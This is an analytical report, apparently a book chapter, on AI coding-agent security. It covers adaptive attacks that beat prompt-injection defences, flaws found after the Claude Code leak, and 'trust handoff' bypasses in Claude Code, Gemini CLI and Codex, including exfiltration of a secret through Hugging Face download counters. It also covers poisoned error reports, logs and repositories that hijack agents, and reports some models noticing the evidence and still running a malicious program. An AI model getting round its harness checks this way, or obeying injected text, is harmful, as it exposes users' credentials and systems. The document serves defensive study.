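An agent's defences are part of its harness, and researchers have come closer to measuring how much knowledge of this part helps an attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden answers), using methods tuned to each defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

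The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general search methods not adapted to the defence. Two of the defences change the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Fixed attacks beat them as rarely as 1% of the time, but a search that revised its text after each failure beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, let through more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth let through 71%.

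The attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues knew the defence, saw how it reacted to each attempt, and had a large computing budget. The search against the detectors also received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether a defence could hold at all, rather than to measure how hard it was to break. Because the attackers had all these advantages at once, most of the study's figures don't show how much knowledge of the defence helped on its own.

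MELON is a defence that has been attacked both with and without knowledge of how it works. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call turns up in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags the data as containing an injected instruction. This works only if the attacker's text has the same effect in both runs. A search that used no knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the real run. When the search could draw on MELON's paper and code, it succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the informed attacker's successful attacks.

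Another defence, Data Sentinel, relies on a secret string. It asks a model to repeat the string while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The method can be public as long as the string stays secret. The attacks got past it every time by redefining the task in terms too mild to trigger the check. Keeping the string secret did not help, because the attacks did not need it.

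Attackers can also make up for a lack of knowledge with persistence. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition against some of the defences, with more than 500 participants. The participants had only limited information about the target, but collectively they beat every scenario in a subset where the automated search beat 69%.

These percentages are specific to the models and attacks tested. Mia, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) reviewed jailbreak research and tested defences on two small models. They found that the defences' effect varied widely with the model, the attack and the part of the agent under attack. The direction of the result in *The Attacker Moves Second* is more reliable than any single number in it.

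### Kerckhoffs's argument and its critics

The case against relying on secrecy is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that one requirement for a good military cipher was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Only the key had to stay secret, and the users had to be able to change it whenever they liked.

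An agent's credentials correspond to the key. GitHub gives the labelling agent a new token for every job, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The system prompt, tool descriptions and permission rules correspond to the design, because the vendor ships the same ones to every customer and can't replace them quickly. Instance knowledge, such as a user's file names and habits, fits neither category well. These details differ between targets, as keys do, but nobody chose them to be hard to guess.

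The argument against relying on secrecy to protect agents is that designs become known sooner or later, that a defence which fails once it is known only delays attackers, and that secrecy keeps out people who would have reported flaws.

There is plenty of evidence that designs become known, since questioning an agent, unpacking its software and waiting for the vendor to make a mistake have all worked. The best counterexample is the weights of closed models, which the Claude Code leak didn't include. The texts that Hofer and colleagues optimised on an open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so closed weights were a barrier for an attacker who had only open models to practise on. But TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs using only GPT-5's answers, which anyone can pay for. Random changes also did as well as gradients on Qwen, so we can't tell from this study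 how much GPT-5's weights would have added. Kerckhoffs would have accepted keeping the weights private, but he would have objected to a defence that fails if they leak, because a vendor can't change a model's weights the way an officer changes a key.

The second premise is right about MELON, but delaying attackers can still be very useful. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire argues that hiding a defence helps most against a first attack, when the attacker has one chance and can't prepare for the defence. Secrecy becomes less useful as attackers make more attempts, learn from each one and share what they learn. It becomes somewhat more useful again if the defender can change the defence between attempts.

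This explains fairly well where secrecy helps an agent. Anyone can install Claude Code and attack their own copy as often as they like without the vendor or a victim noticing, so keeping a rule in that software secret does little to protect it. Someone attacking a private email assistant can rehearse on the same product, but not with the victim's mail and requests, and may get only one message in front of the agent and never find out what happened. The difference shows in GPT-5's results, where a single run succeeded 4.7% of the time but 24 runs found a way in on almost a third of the pairs. The labelling agent is at the other extreme from the email assistant, since a stranger can open one issue after another and read the agent's response to each.

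The time gained by secrecy is useful only if someone uses it to make repairs. A vendor that knows of a flaw in its permission rules can fix it in the next release, so keeping the flaw secret for a few days does little harm. But there is no such release to wait for when the flaw is a model's tendency to follow a well-written bill.

Anyone can check an open agent's code, while a vendor that hides its code has to find its mistakes alone or rely on outsiders, who find fewer of them with more effort. The objection to openness is that attackers can use a published flaw at once, while users are safe only after the vendor has written a fix and they have installed it. In Swire's model, whether openness helps security is an empirical question that depends on how many readers are helpful, how many are hostile, and how quickly defenders can act on what they read.

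### The Claude Code leak as a test

The March 2026 leak made a closed harness public within hours, so it should show how much secrecy protects an agent. Two security companies, Adversa AI and Phoenix Security, soon reported flaws that they linked to the leak.

Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes how the agent stopped applying a user's list of forbidden commands when a command had more than 50 parts. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reports that researchers found this limit by examining the leaked source. Adversa quotes a developer's comment from that source explaining why the limit exists, which the minified package would not have shown. But according to Adversa, the faulty code was in every public build, and a command with 51 parts produced an on-screen message that these were "too many to safety-check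 individually". A tester who tried long commands could have found the flaw without reading any code.

The work at Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* depended more on the source.

Phoenix used AI models to search the leaked code and found more than 100 suspected flaws. It narrowed these to eight and confirmed three. In each, Claude Code passed outside text to the system's command shell without checking it. The text came from an environment variable (a named setting that programs inherit from the system), a file name, or a setting that tells the agent how to fetch credentials. Phoenix reported the credential flaw to Anthropic at 21:13 UTC on 31 March, the day the leak became public.

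Phoenix used the leaked source but may not have needed it. It lists version 2.1.87 as affected, one release before the version that leaked, so the same faulty code was already on users' disks in minified form. Minifying can't rename the built-in functions that start a shell or the environment variables that a program reads. Someone could have found the same lines by searching the package for those names, with more effort. Finding the flaw in the credential setting may not have required even that search, because anyone who used the setting knew that it ran a command.

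Researchers had also found serious flaws before the leak. On 25 February, about five weeks earlier, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported in *Caught in the Hook* that a project's settings files could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands or give away the user's Anthropic API key as soon as the user opened the project.

| Flaw in Claude Code | Did the finders use the March leak? | Another way to find it |
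|---|---|---|
| Project settings that run commands or expose a key | No, they published before it | They had already found it |
| Forbidden commands allowed after 50 parts | Yes | Trying a long command and reading the message |
| Environment variable passed to the shell | Yes | Searching the minified package |
| File name passed to the shell | Yes | Searching the minified package, or testing odd file names |
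| Credential setting passed to the shell | Yes | Using the setting |

The last column is a judgement about what was possible, not about whether anyone would have taken the trouble. Within days of the leak, four flaws came to light in code that had already shipped, which is some evidence that readable source makes flaws easier to find. But the publicity may also have contributed, by drawing researchers to a product they would otherwise have left alone. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Phoenix's search on the minified package of the same version and compare the results.

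Openness seems to have worked for the flaw that Adversa reported after the leak. The report first advised users on what to do until a fix arrived, and on 4 April Adversa added a note that version 2.1.90 appeared to contain one. Attackers could briefly read about the flaw while some users still had it, but the fix came within days.

A reviewer's report protects users only if the vendor agrees that there is something to fix, and Anthropic did not accept that Phoenix's findings were flaws. It said that running the credential command was intended behaviour, and it closed the report on the environment variable on the grounds that anyone who can set such a variable on a victim's machine can already run code there. Phoenix replied that a file in a project can set one too. By then the details were public. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* says that all three flaws still worked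 on version 2.1.91 on 3 April. Three days later they had entries in the public register of flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) gives the credential flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) names VulnCheck, a security company, as the source for the environment variable flaw.

Knowing about a gap in the harness was also not always enough to exploit it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports Adversa's finding that Claude itself recognised some obviously malicious commands in tests and refused to run them. An attacker would still have had to make the command look like part of an ordinary build. The same article quotes Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, who said the leaked code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight into how the agent enforces permissions.

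All of these reports describe demonstrations by researchers, and none identifies a victim attacked with knowledge from the leak. Criminals did exploit the leak in a simpler way, which required no flaw in Claude Code and no understanding of how it works. WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* describes fake GitHub repositories that claimed to offer improved copies of the leaked program, one of them with the usage limits supposedly removed. People who downloaded it reportedly got software that steals passwords or routes strangers' traffic through their computer.

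## Safety checks that one part of the agent makes and another relies on

The flaws that Adversa and Phoenix found were failures to apply a rule or check a piece of text. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, looked for less visible flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and presented his results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In most of his cases, a check worked as designed, and the flaw arose when another part of the harness relied on the result.

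### What the injection delivers and what the handoff adds

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a pattern in which a product marks something as safe at one stage and a later component uses it with more authority than the original decision accounted for. This is a trust handoff. The mark may be an explicit label in the code, such as "read-only", or just the fact that a command got past a filter.

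A trust handoff is different from plain prompt injection, although attackers usually need both. Suppose the text of issue 412 gets the labelling agent to apply "question" instead of "bug". The injection has worked, but the attacker has gained nothing beyond what the owner allowed the agent to do. Now suppose the owner also lets the agent run one harmless command without asking, and the text gets the model to request a form of that command that starts a different program. The injection again delivered the request, but this time a handoff gave the attacker a power that the owner never meant the agent to have. A rough test for a handoff is whether the owner's rules, applied as the owner understood them, would have stopped the action.

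In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in every case he found. Anthropic's security documentation for its GitHub action warns that hidden instructions may get past its filters, so the protection has to come from the harness. To exploit a handoff, an attacker has to know what a check covers and what the component that relies on it will do.

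Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in the default configurations so that no vendor could blame a customer's settings. The agents ran on CI runners in headless mode, with no person present to approve their actions. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports Novee's finding that more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations.

### Claude Code: a Git option that starts a program

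Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code can run in two modes. In one, the project writes the prompt and chooses the tools. In the other, somebody mentions the agent in an issue, and Anthropic's defaults determine what it may do. Meged chose the second mode because Anthropic makes the decisions there. Anthropic has to approve some tools in advance, or the agent could do nothing without a person. It approved reading, writing and editing files, and a few commands of Git, the program that records changes to code. One of them sends changes to another copy of the repository.

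Anthropic knew that approving shell commands in advance was risky, so it screened them with the 23 checks that the March leak exposed. The checks look for ways of hiding a second command inside the first, such as backticks, pipes and other characters with a special meaning to the shell. Meged found a way around them in Git's manual. The sending command has an option that names the program to start at the receiving end, normally another computer. If the destination is the current folder, Git starts that program on the same machine, through the shell. The option contains none of the characters that the checks look for.

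In this case, the allowlist and the 23 checks applied the label "safe Git command", and Git acted on it. The checks had examined how the shell would interpret the line, but Git interpreted one of the words as a program to run. An outsider who opened an issue and mentioned the agent could obtain the repository token, Anthropic's API key and every other secret in the workflow.

Anthropic responded by removing general shell access from the defaults. The agent kept its file tools, restricted to the workspace (the project's folder), and a short explicit list of shell commands. This was probably better than adding a check for the one option, because Git offers several ways to start another program. DeepSeek-Reasonix had its flaw because its developers blocked some of these ways and missed one.

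### Claude Code: two lists of read-only commands

The next flaw was in Claude Code itself, so changing the action's defaults had not fixed it. Claude Code has a list of more than 40 read-only commands that it runs without asking. A second list, which names the commands restricted to reading files in the workspace, was shorter. It included `cat`, which prints a file, but not `tac`, which prints the lines in reverse order, or several commands that print a file with different spacing or line breaks. Claude Code therefore blocked `cat` on a system file outside the workspace but ran `tac` on the same file without a prompt.

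Here the longer list labelled `tac` "read-only", and the part of the harness that approves commands acted on that label. The label was accurate, since `tac` changes nothing. But it means only that a command can't alter files, and the harness used it to decide that the command could run unsupervised, which also depends on which files the command reads. On a CI runner, those files can include secrets, because workflows usually pass secrets to programs as environment variables, and Linux makes each running program's variables available as a file.

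Anthropic first replied that reading files outside the workspace was not part of its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that a way of getting data out would be interesting. Meged found one in a display option in the action, which copied the result of every tool call into the job's summary on GitHub. To get the path of the secrets file past a check on paths, he used quotation marks, which the shell discards before it opens the file. The agent then read the file, and the display option published its contents in the summary.

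On its own, reading seemed harmless because nothing left the machine, and publishing the results seemed harmless as long as the agent had read only project files. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes a similar leak from another Anthropic tool, Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security problems. Aonan Guan, a security researcher working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, put instructions in the title of a pull request. The tool then posted its own credentials as "findings" in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

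Anthropic fixed Meged's second finding by closing the reporting channel. The agent could still read files outside the workspace, because Anthropic did not regard that as the flaw.

### Claude Code: a secret sent through download counters

After two rounds of fixes, the agent could read a secret but had no obvious way to send it anywhere. However, one default tool, WebFetch, could still load pages from the internet. It asks for permission before contacting an unfamiliar host, but Anthropic had approved about 98 hosts in advance so that the agent could look up documentation without interruptions. These included documentation sites, cloud providers and package registries. The harness checked this list first. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, a match also bypassed any restrictions the user had placed on the agent's tools.

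The design partly guarded against data leaving the machine. The approved hosts would not accept uploads through WebFetch, and the tool followed redirects only within the same host, so an approved site couldn't redirect a request to an attacker's server. But one approved host was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Anthropic had approved the bare host name, which covered every page on the site, including an attacker's. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's configuration file as a download and shows the total publicly.

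Meged created 64 model repositories, one for each character that could occur in the secret. Following the planted instructions, the agent looked at one character and fetched the file from the matching repository. Meged then checked which repository's counter had gone up, and repeated the process for the next character.

A choice among 64 addresses carries

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

of information, because 2⁶ = 64. That is one whole character from an alphabet of 64, enough for capital and small letters, the ten digits and two other symbols. A secret of 40 such characters contains at most 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so the agent can give it away in 40 requests. With *k* addresses, a secret of *b* bits takes about *b* / log₂ *k* requests. Two addresses would carry one bit at a time and need 240 requests, while 4,096 addresses would carry 12 bits at a time and need only 20. The counters show how many requests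 arrived but not in which order, so an attacker with a single set of 64 has to read them after every character. A separate set for each position would avoid this, at the cost of 40 × 64 = 2,560 repositories.

No request contained any part of the secret. Meged described the channel as having "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". The fetches wrote nothing on the runner, but each one changed a number on Hugging Face's servers that the attacker could read. Whoever compiled the host list had labelled its hosts "safe to fetch from", and WebFetch relied on that label. The label covered what a documentation site might send back to the agent, but not the information the agent sends out by choosing which address to fetch.

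Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. MITRE lists every earlier version back to 0.2.54 as affected. One of its classifications for the flaw is "covert storage channel", a long-established category in which one program passes information to another by changing something both can observe. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June. The flaw's severity score was 6.0 (medium), partly because an attacker first has to get text into the agent's input. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw six days after the advisory.

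Meged thinks harnesses should check again when a component uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label. This would have been enough for `tac`, because a check when the file was opened would have detected a path outside the workspace. It would not have stopped the download-counter attack. Each of the 40 requests was for a small public file on a legitimate site, so a check that examines one request at a time would have approved them all. The harm came from the agent choosing the addresses after reading a secret. To prevent that, the harness would have to track what the model has read or stop approving sites where strangers can publish.

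### Gemini CLI: a secret hidden from one process

Google's repository for Gemini CLI used the agent to sort issues, and the workflow started whenever any GitHub user opened one. The agent ran in "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call automatically. For protection, Google relied on keeping credentials away from the commands the agent ran and on limiting which commands it could run.

When one program starts another, the first is the parent process and the second is the child, which normally inherits a copy of the parent's environment variables. Gemini CLI removed the repository token and the Gemini API key from that copy before it started a command, so a command that listed its own variables would find neither. The parent still had both, however, and Linux allowed the child to open the file containing the parent's variables. The workflow let an agent that reads strangers' issues run commands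 on the assumption that the code starting the child had left no secrets within reach, but that code had removed them only from the child's copy.

GitHub's Copilot agent had the same gap. Techzine reports that GitHub had removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned its output for secrets and put a firewall on its network access, and that Guan got past all three. The parent process still held the variables, and the shell could list them. He had the agent encode the secrets so that the scanner didn't recognise them, then send them out through an ordinary Git push, which the firewall permitted. This leaked four credentials. GitHub at first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation". Microsoft found a similar flaw in Anthropic's GitHub action, where the shell had no access to a secret but the file-reading tool did. Three companies probably made this mistake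 because removing variables from the shell's copy is a small change, while moving a credential out of the agent's reach requires deciding which other program should hold it.

### Gemini CLI: an allowlist checked only at the start

The allowlist should have stopped the agent from running a command that could open the parent's file. Google's workflow permitted `echo`, which prints text, and a command for viewing an issue. Meged found that the harness checked these entries at the start, when it registered its tools, and confirmed only that a command was not empty and that its path existed. It did not check the commands the model later requested against the list. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), confirms that in yolo mode, an entry permitting only `echo` allowed any command.

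The maintainer set the label "restricted shell" by writing a list of allowed commands, but the part of the harness that runs commands acted on the label without applying the restriction. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort issues from strangers, so maintainers who followed the advice believed they had a protection that did not exist. They would have had to test a forbidden command or read the harness's public code to find the problem, because their own configuration did not reveal it.

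Together, the two flaws let a stranger with no privileges obtain the workflow's secrets and write access to a repository with more than 100,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark). Anyone who could change that code could reach the many people who install it. Google's advisory, published on 24 April 2026, rates the severity at the maximum of 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory to CVE-2026-12537. The score is not directly comparable with the 6.0 for the download counters, because Google used version 3.1 of the CVSS scale and Anthropic's advisory used version 4.0. But the flaws also differ in effect, since the one in Gemini CLI let an attacker run commands and change code, whereas the download counters could only leak data.

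From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI also applies the allowlist to each command in yolo mode. The same release stopped the agent from automatically trusting a project's folder in headless mode. Google warned that workflows relying on commands outside their own allowlists might now fail silently. Meged praised Google for calling its advisory an update to the trust model, which he thought described the problem better than presenting it as a series of separate bug fixes.

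Enforcing the allowlist stops the attack Meged demonstrated, because neither of the two permitted commands is meant for reading files. But the advisory describes no change to the parent process's variables. If they are still readable, a maintainer could expose them again by adding a general file-reading command to the allowlist.

### Codex: a checked answer and an unchecked folder

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same job. The first pass read an issue written by a stranger and classified it, and ordinary code then checked the classification. The second pass held a GitHub token and applied the label. This arrangement was careful in one respect, because the first pass had no token and the second received only the checked classification.

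However, both passes worked in the same folder. Codex loads AGENTS.md from its folder as instructions each time it starts, and the first pass could write to that folder. An attacker could therefore write an issue that got the first pass to leave instructions in AGENTS.md, and the second pass would load them as if the project's developers had written them. The check between the passes succeeded because the classification was in order. In Meged's terms, the check set the label "validated" and the second pass acted on it, but the check had covered only the classification and not the folder that the first pass also handed over.

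The Codex sandbox protected some files from changes by the agent, including Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points. If the agent wrote a malicious hook, it would run the next time the user committed a change, outside the sandbox and with the user's permissions. AGENTS.md can have a comparable effect on the agent's next run, but the sandbox did not protect it.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs, each with a fresh copy of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. The separate copies are the most dependable of these changes because they work even if another file turns out to be dangerous. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, which leaves part of the work to customers. Organisations that run several passes in one folder may still have the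 flaw, since changing OpenAI's own workflow file doesn't change theirs.

### Claude Code: deny rules that lapsed above 50 commands

The flaw Adversa AI found after the leak also involves one part of the harness relying on another, though it did not come from Meged's work. Claude Code lets users write deny rules, such as one that forbids `curl`, a program that exchanges data with web servers. Shell users can join many commands into one line, so the harness splits the line and analyses each part. Adversa found an internal ticket recording that this analysis froze the interface on complicated lines. Anthropic's developers therefore capped it at 50 parts. Above the cap, the harness skipped the analysis and returned "ask", which leaves the decision to a person.

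In the source code, the developers described asking the user as a safe default and called 50 "generous", since legitimate users don't write longer lines. That is probably true of people typing commands by hand, but in an agent the model writes the line, and it may be following a project's build instructions, which an attacker can make as long as necessary. SecurityWeek adds that lines over the cap skipped the checks for hidden commands as well as the deny rules.

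The analyser's "ask" meant that it had not established whether the line was safe, but the approval prompt presented this as an ordinary choice. In Adversa's test, Claude Code blocked `curl` on its own because of the deny rule. When the same `curl` came after 50 commands that do nothing, Claude Code asked the user whether to proceed, and ran it if the user agreed. The prompt did not mention that the user had forbidden one of the commands. Adversa says that in headless mode the harness could approve the prompt automatically, so nobody would notice.

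The developers had put a slow analysis and the fast deny-rule lookup behind the same limit, so cutting off the analysis also cut off the lookup. Adversa instead blames the cost of tokens, arguing that security checks compete with the user's work for the same paid computation. But its own evidence points to the simpler cause, because the ticket was about a frozen interface and comparing a command with a deny rule is, as Adversa says, string matching that takes little computation. Ordinary code can do it without querying the model. A newer parser in the same source code, which Anthropic had not enabled in public versions, checked the deny rules before giving up on a long line.

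Adversa suggested either refusing lines above the limit or applying the deny rules first. The second option would keep the interface responsive and still enforce the rules. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.90 called the flaw "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation".

### Five ways in which the checks failed

Meged sees the same architectural assumption in all three vendors' products, and he advises maintainers to trace every "safe" label to whatever acts on it. The term "trust handoff" covers all these cases, but they result from different programming mistakes and need different repairs.

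| What went wrong | Where | What the check established | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of one string | Git option in Claude Code | The shell would find no second command | Git started a program named in the option |
| Two lists that disagree | `tac` in Claude Code | The command changes nothing | It read a file outside the workspace |
| A secret hidden but not moved | Gemini CLI; Copilot | The child's variables held no secrets | The child read the parent's variables |
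| A shared workspace | Codex | The classification was valid | The second pass loaded instructions left by the first |
| A check made too early | Allowlist in Gemini CLI; approved hosts in Claude Code | An entry existed; the host was a useful source | The harness ran any command; the agent fetched an attacker's pages |

Copilot's secret scanner also belongs in the first row, because it looked for credentials in their usual form, and the attacker knew how to decode another form. The deny rules are closest to the last row, because the harness counted the commands first and, based on the count, ended its analysis without checking the rules.

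A single list for both purposes would have prevented the `tac` flaw, and separate folders prevent the one in Codex. Flaws that arise when two programs interpret the same string differently are harder to prevent, because the checker would have to interpret every command exactly as the program that receives it does. Anthropic avoided the problem by removing the command, but this also removed a feature.

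Much of the knowledge needed to exploit these handoffs was public. Meged had readable source for Claude Code by the time of his talk, since his slides showed parts of it under their original file names. The source may have saved him time, but command names and host names are also legible in a minified package. The workflows he attacked were in public repositories, as are the harnesses of Codex and Gemini CLI. Some of the decisive facts were about other software and services. Git's manual describes how the Git option behaves, the readable variables are a feature of Linux, and Hugging Face's documentation explains how it counts downloads.

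## Text the agent believes because of where it came from

The download counters worked because Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face, where strangers can publish. Agents have a similar problem with the text they read. When an agent queries a service its owner uses, the model tends to treat the answer as the operator's own words, even though at many services the operator writes only the template and outsiders supply the content. Error trackers, firewalls, help desks and code hosts all exist partly to collect text from unvetted outsiders.

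Such text can reach an agent as a tool description, as a tool result, or as material that the user asked it to examine. A tool's operator writes its description, so an attack through the description needs a dishonest operator. A tool result can be hostile even if the operator is honest, because it may include text from anyone who can write to the service the tool reads. The user may already suspect the material they want examined, such as the code of an unfamiliar library, but the agent has to read it to do its job.

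### Tool descriptions

The harness usually puts tool descriptions in the model's input before the agent has called any tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that exploit this, and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier (a service for automating office work) and Cursor among those affected. *Enhance MCP and Native Tool Security*, a feature request on Cursor's user forum, summarises the attack. Instructions hidden in the description of a seemingly harmless tool direct the model to read private files, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and to pass on their contents during ordinary work.

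The same request mentions a later demonstration in which a malicious server got an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which the agent could reach through a separate, trusted connection. The model reads every server's tool descriptions in one input, so text from one server can affect how the agent uses another server's tools.

Claude Code and Cursor have since begun to show the model only tool names at first, the change that Xie and colleagues considered decisive against their own attack. This keeps a malicious description out of tasks unrelated to the tool. It should help less when the tool's name makes it look useful for the task, and the attacker chooses that name. Reading the descriptions before connecting a server isn't a complete defense either, because the server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

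### Error reports that anyone can file

Tool poisoning requires the victim to connect the agent to a malicious server, but Tenet Security, an Israeli company, found a way to attack agents through a legitimate one.

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A program sends its reports with a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), and a website's key is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says the key is safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read any. It acknowledges that anyone with the key can send reports containing "any information they want", but calls such abuse rare. This was reasonable while only people read the reports, since a fake one would mostly waste a developer's time.

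Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on agents that read error reports from Sentry, an error-tracking service. The attacker copies the Sentry key from a website and uses it to submit an error report with a "Resolution" section that recommends a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the attacker formats the text to look identical to Sentry's own template when the agent receives it. Later, when a developer asks the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command, which downloads and starts the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. That program can read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials on the machine.

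The attacker has to know the key, the format of Sentry's reports, and that coding agents tend to carry out fixes that a report recommends. The key is public, any Sentry customer can look at the format, and anyone can see that agents do this by running one. The attacker can't know whether a developer at the target will ask an agent to work through the reports, but sending a report takes almost no effort.

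According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack worked in 85% of Tenet's controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and it worked even when the agents were told to ignore untrusted data. The 85% combines all three products, so it could hide large differences between them. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations. This seems to be the number whose keys Tenet could find, which is larger than the number that let an agent read their error reports. Tenet has an interest in the result, because it sells protection for running agents and concludes that an attack like this can be caught only while the agent is running. But Sentry's documentation confirms that outsiders can submit what they like.

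Tenet reported the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one particular string. Sentry has a point, because it has no general way to tell a real crash from an invented one. It could perhaps stop submitted text from imitating Sentry's headings, but the text would still contain the instruction.

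Sentry also has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. Tenet later showed that Seer could adopt the fake resolution and pass it to Cursor as its own finding. The stranger's advice then came from Sentry's own software, so a rule that Cursor should trust Seer but distrust raw error reports would not have helped.

### Firewall logs

Tenet's researchers presented another version at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, in which a blocked request delivers the attack. Cloudflare's firewall stands between a website and its visitors, and can keep a verbatim record of the suspicious requests it blocks. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block and puts instructions in the User-Agent header, where a browser normally identifies itself. The instructions are written to look like a security scanner's finding about the site's DNS records, which determine where its web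 and email traffic goes. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent applies the supposed fix, which redirects traffic to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying the attack "worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code". SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, which by then was no longer Anthropic's newest Sonnet model. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 60% to 98%. The agent also needed permission to read the firewall's log and change DNS records. Tenet found 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a set-up that might be susceptible.

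Tenet's researchers attacked Datadog, a monitoring service, in a similar way. Websites use a Datadog key to send log entries, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public. The researchers used a planted alert to get Claude Code, again with Sonnet 4.6, to run a command and give away credentials.

An agent that reads security logs can do harm without changing anything. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour from the same conference, points out that attackers write much of what these logs contain. Their text can lead an agent to dismiss a real intrusion or spend time on a false one. Removing the agent's permission to change DNS records wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the report it gives the analyst.

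### Code the agent was asked to check

Some attackers already put text in their code for AI inspectors to read. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions meant to mislead its automated detection.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, tested a more ambitious version in 2026 under the name Friendly Fire. Its researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up map coordinates. They then asked Claude Code (tested with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (tested with GPT-5.5) to "perform security testing" on the folder. Neither agent had any plug-ins or MCP servers. Both used a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands it rates as safe and a person decides on the rest.

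One of the added files was a malicious program that geopy's own code never called. A script named as a security checker mentioned several well-known testing tools and also started the malicious program. The README, the introductory file that most projects have, recommended running the script before proposing changes. The README's text read like an ordinary note for contributors and contained no orders addressed to an AI.

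The researchers had also noticed that Claude Code often takes a program apart before running it, so they prepared for that inspection. They added the source code of a real, harmless checker under a matching name and copied pieces of text from it into the malicious program. When Claude Code compared the two, it found the shared text and treated the program as a compiled version of the harmless source.

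Both agents ran the program without asking the user. AI Now had designed the files for Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked unchanged on the two other Claude models and on GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the program and its supposed source were not part of the original geopy, and in some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source. These cases are the most informative part of the study, because the models found the evidence and ran the program anyway.

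AI Now repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so the study shows that the attack is possible on these models but not how reliable it is. The request to "perform security testing" also made the attack easier, because running a project's own security script is a fair reading of it. A request only to read the code might have turned out differently. The demonstration stopped once the program ran and did not include an escape from a sandbox. AI Now informed both vendors, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies.

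### Installation instructions

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what agents do when a README's installation instructions are poisoned. They built twelve small Python projects with working code, planted one fault in the set-up files of each, and asked agents to set the project up, without hinting at security. They tested nine combinations of harness and model. A run counted as "caught" only if the agent avoided or reported the fault before installing, since a malicious package can run code during installation.

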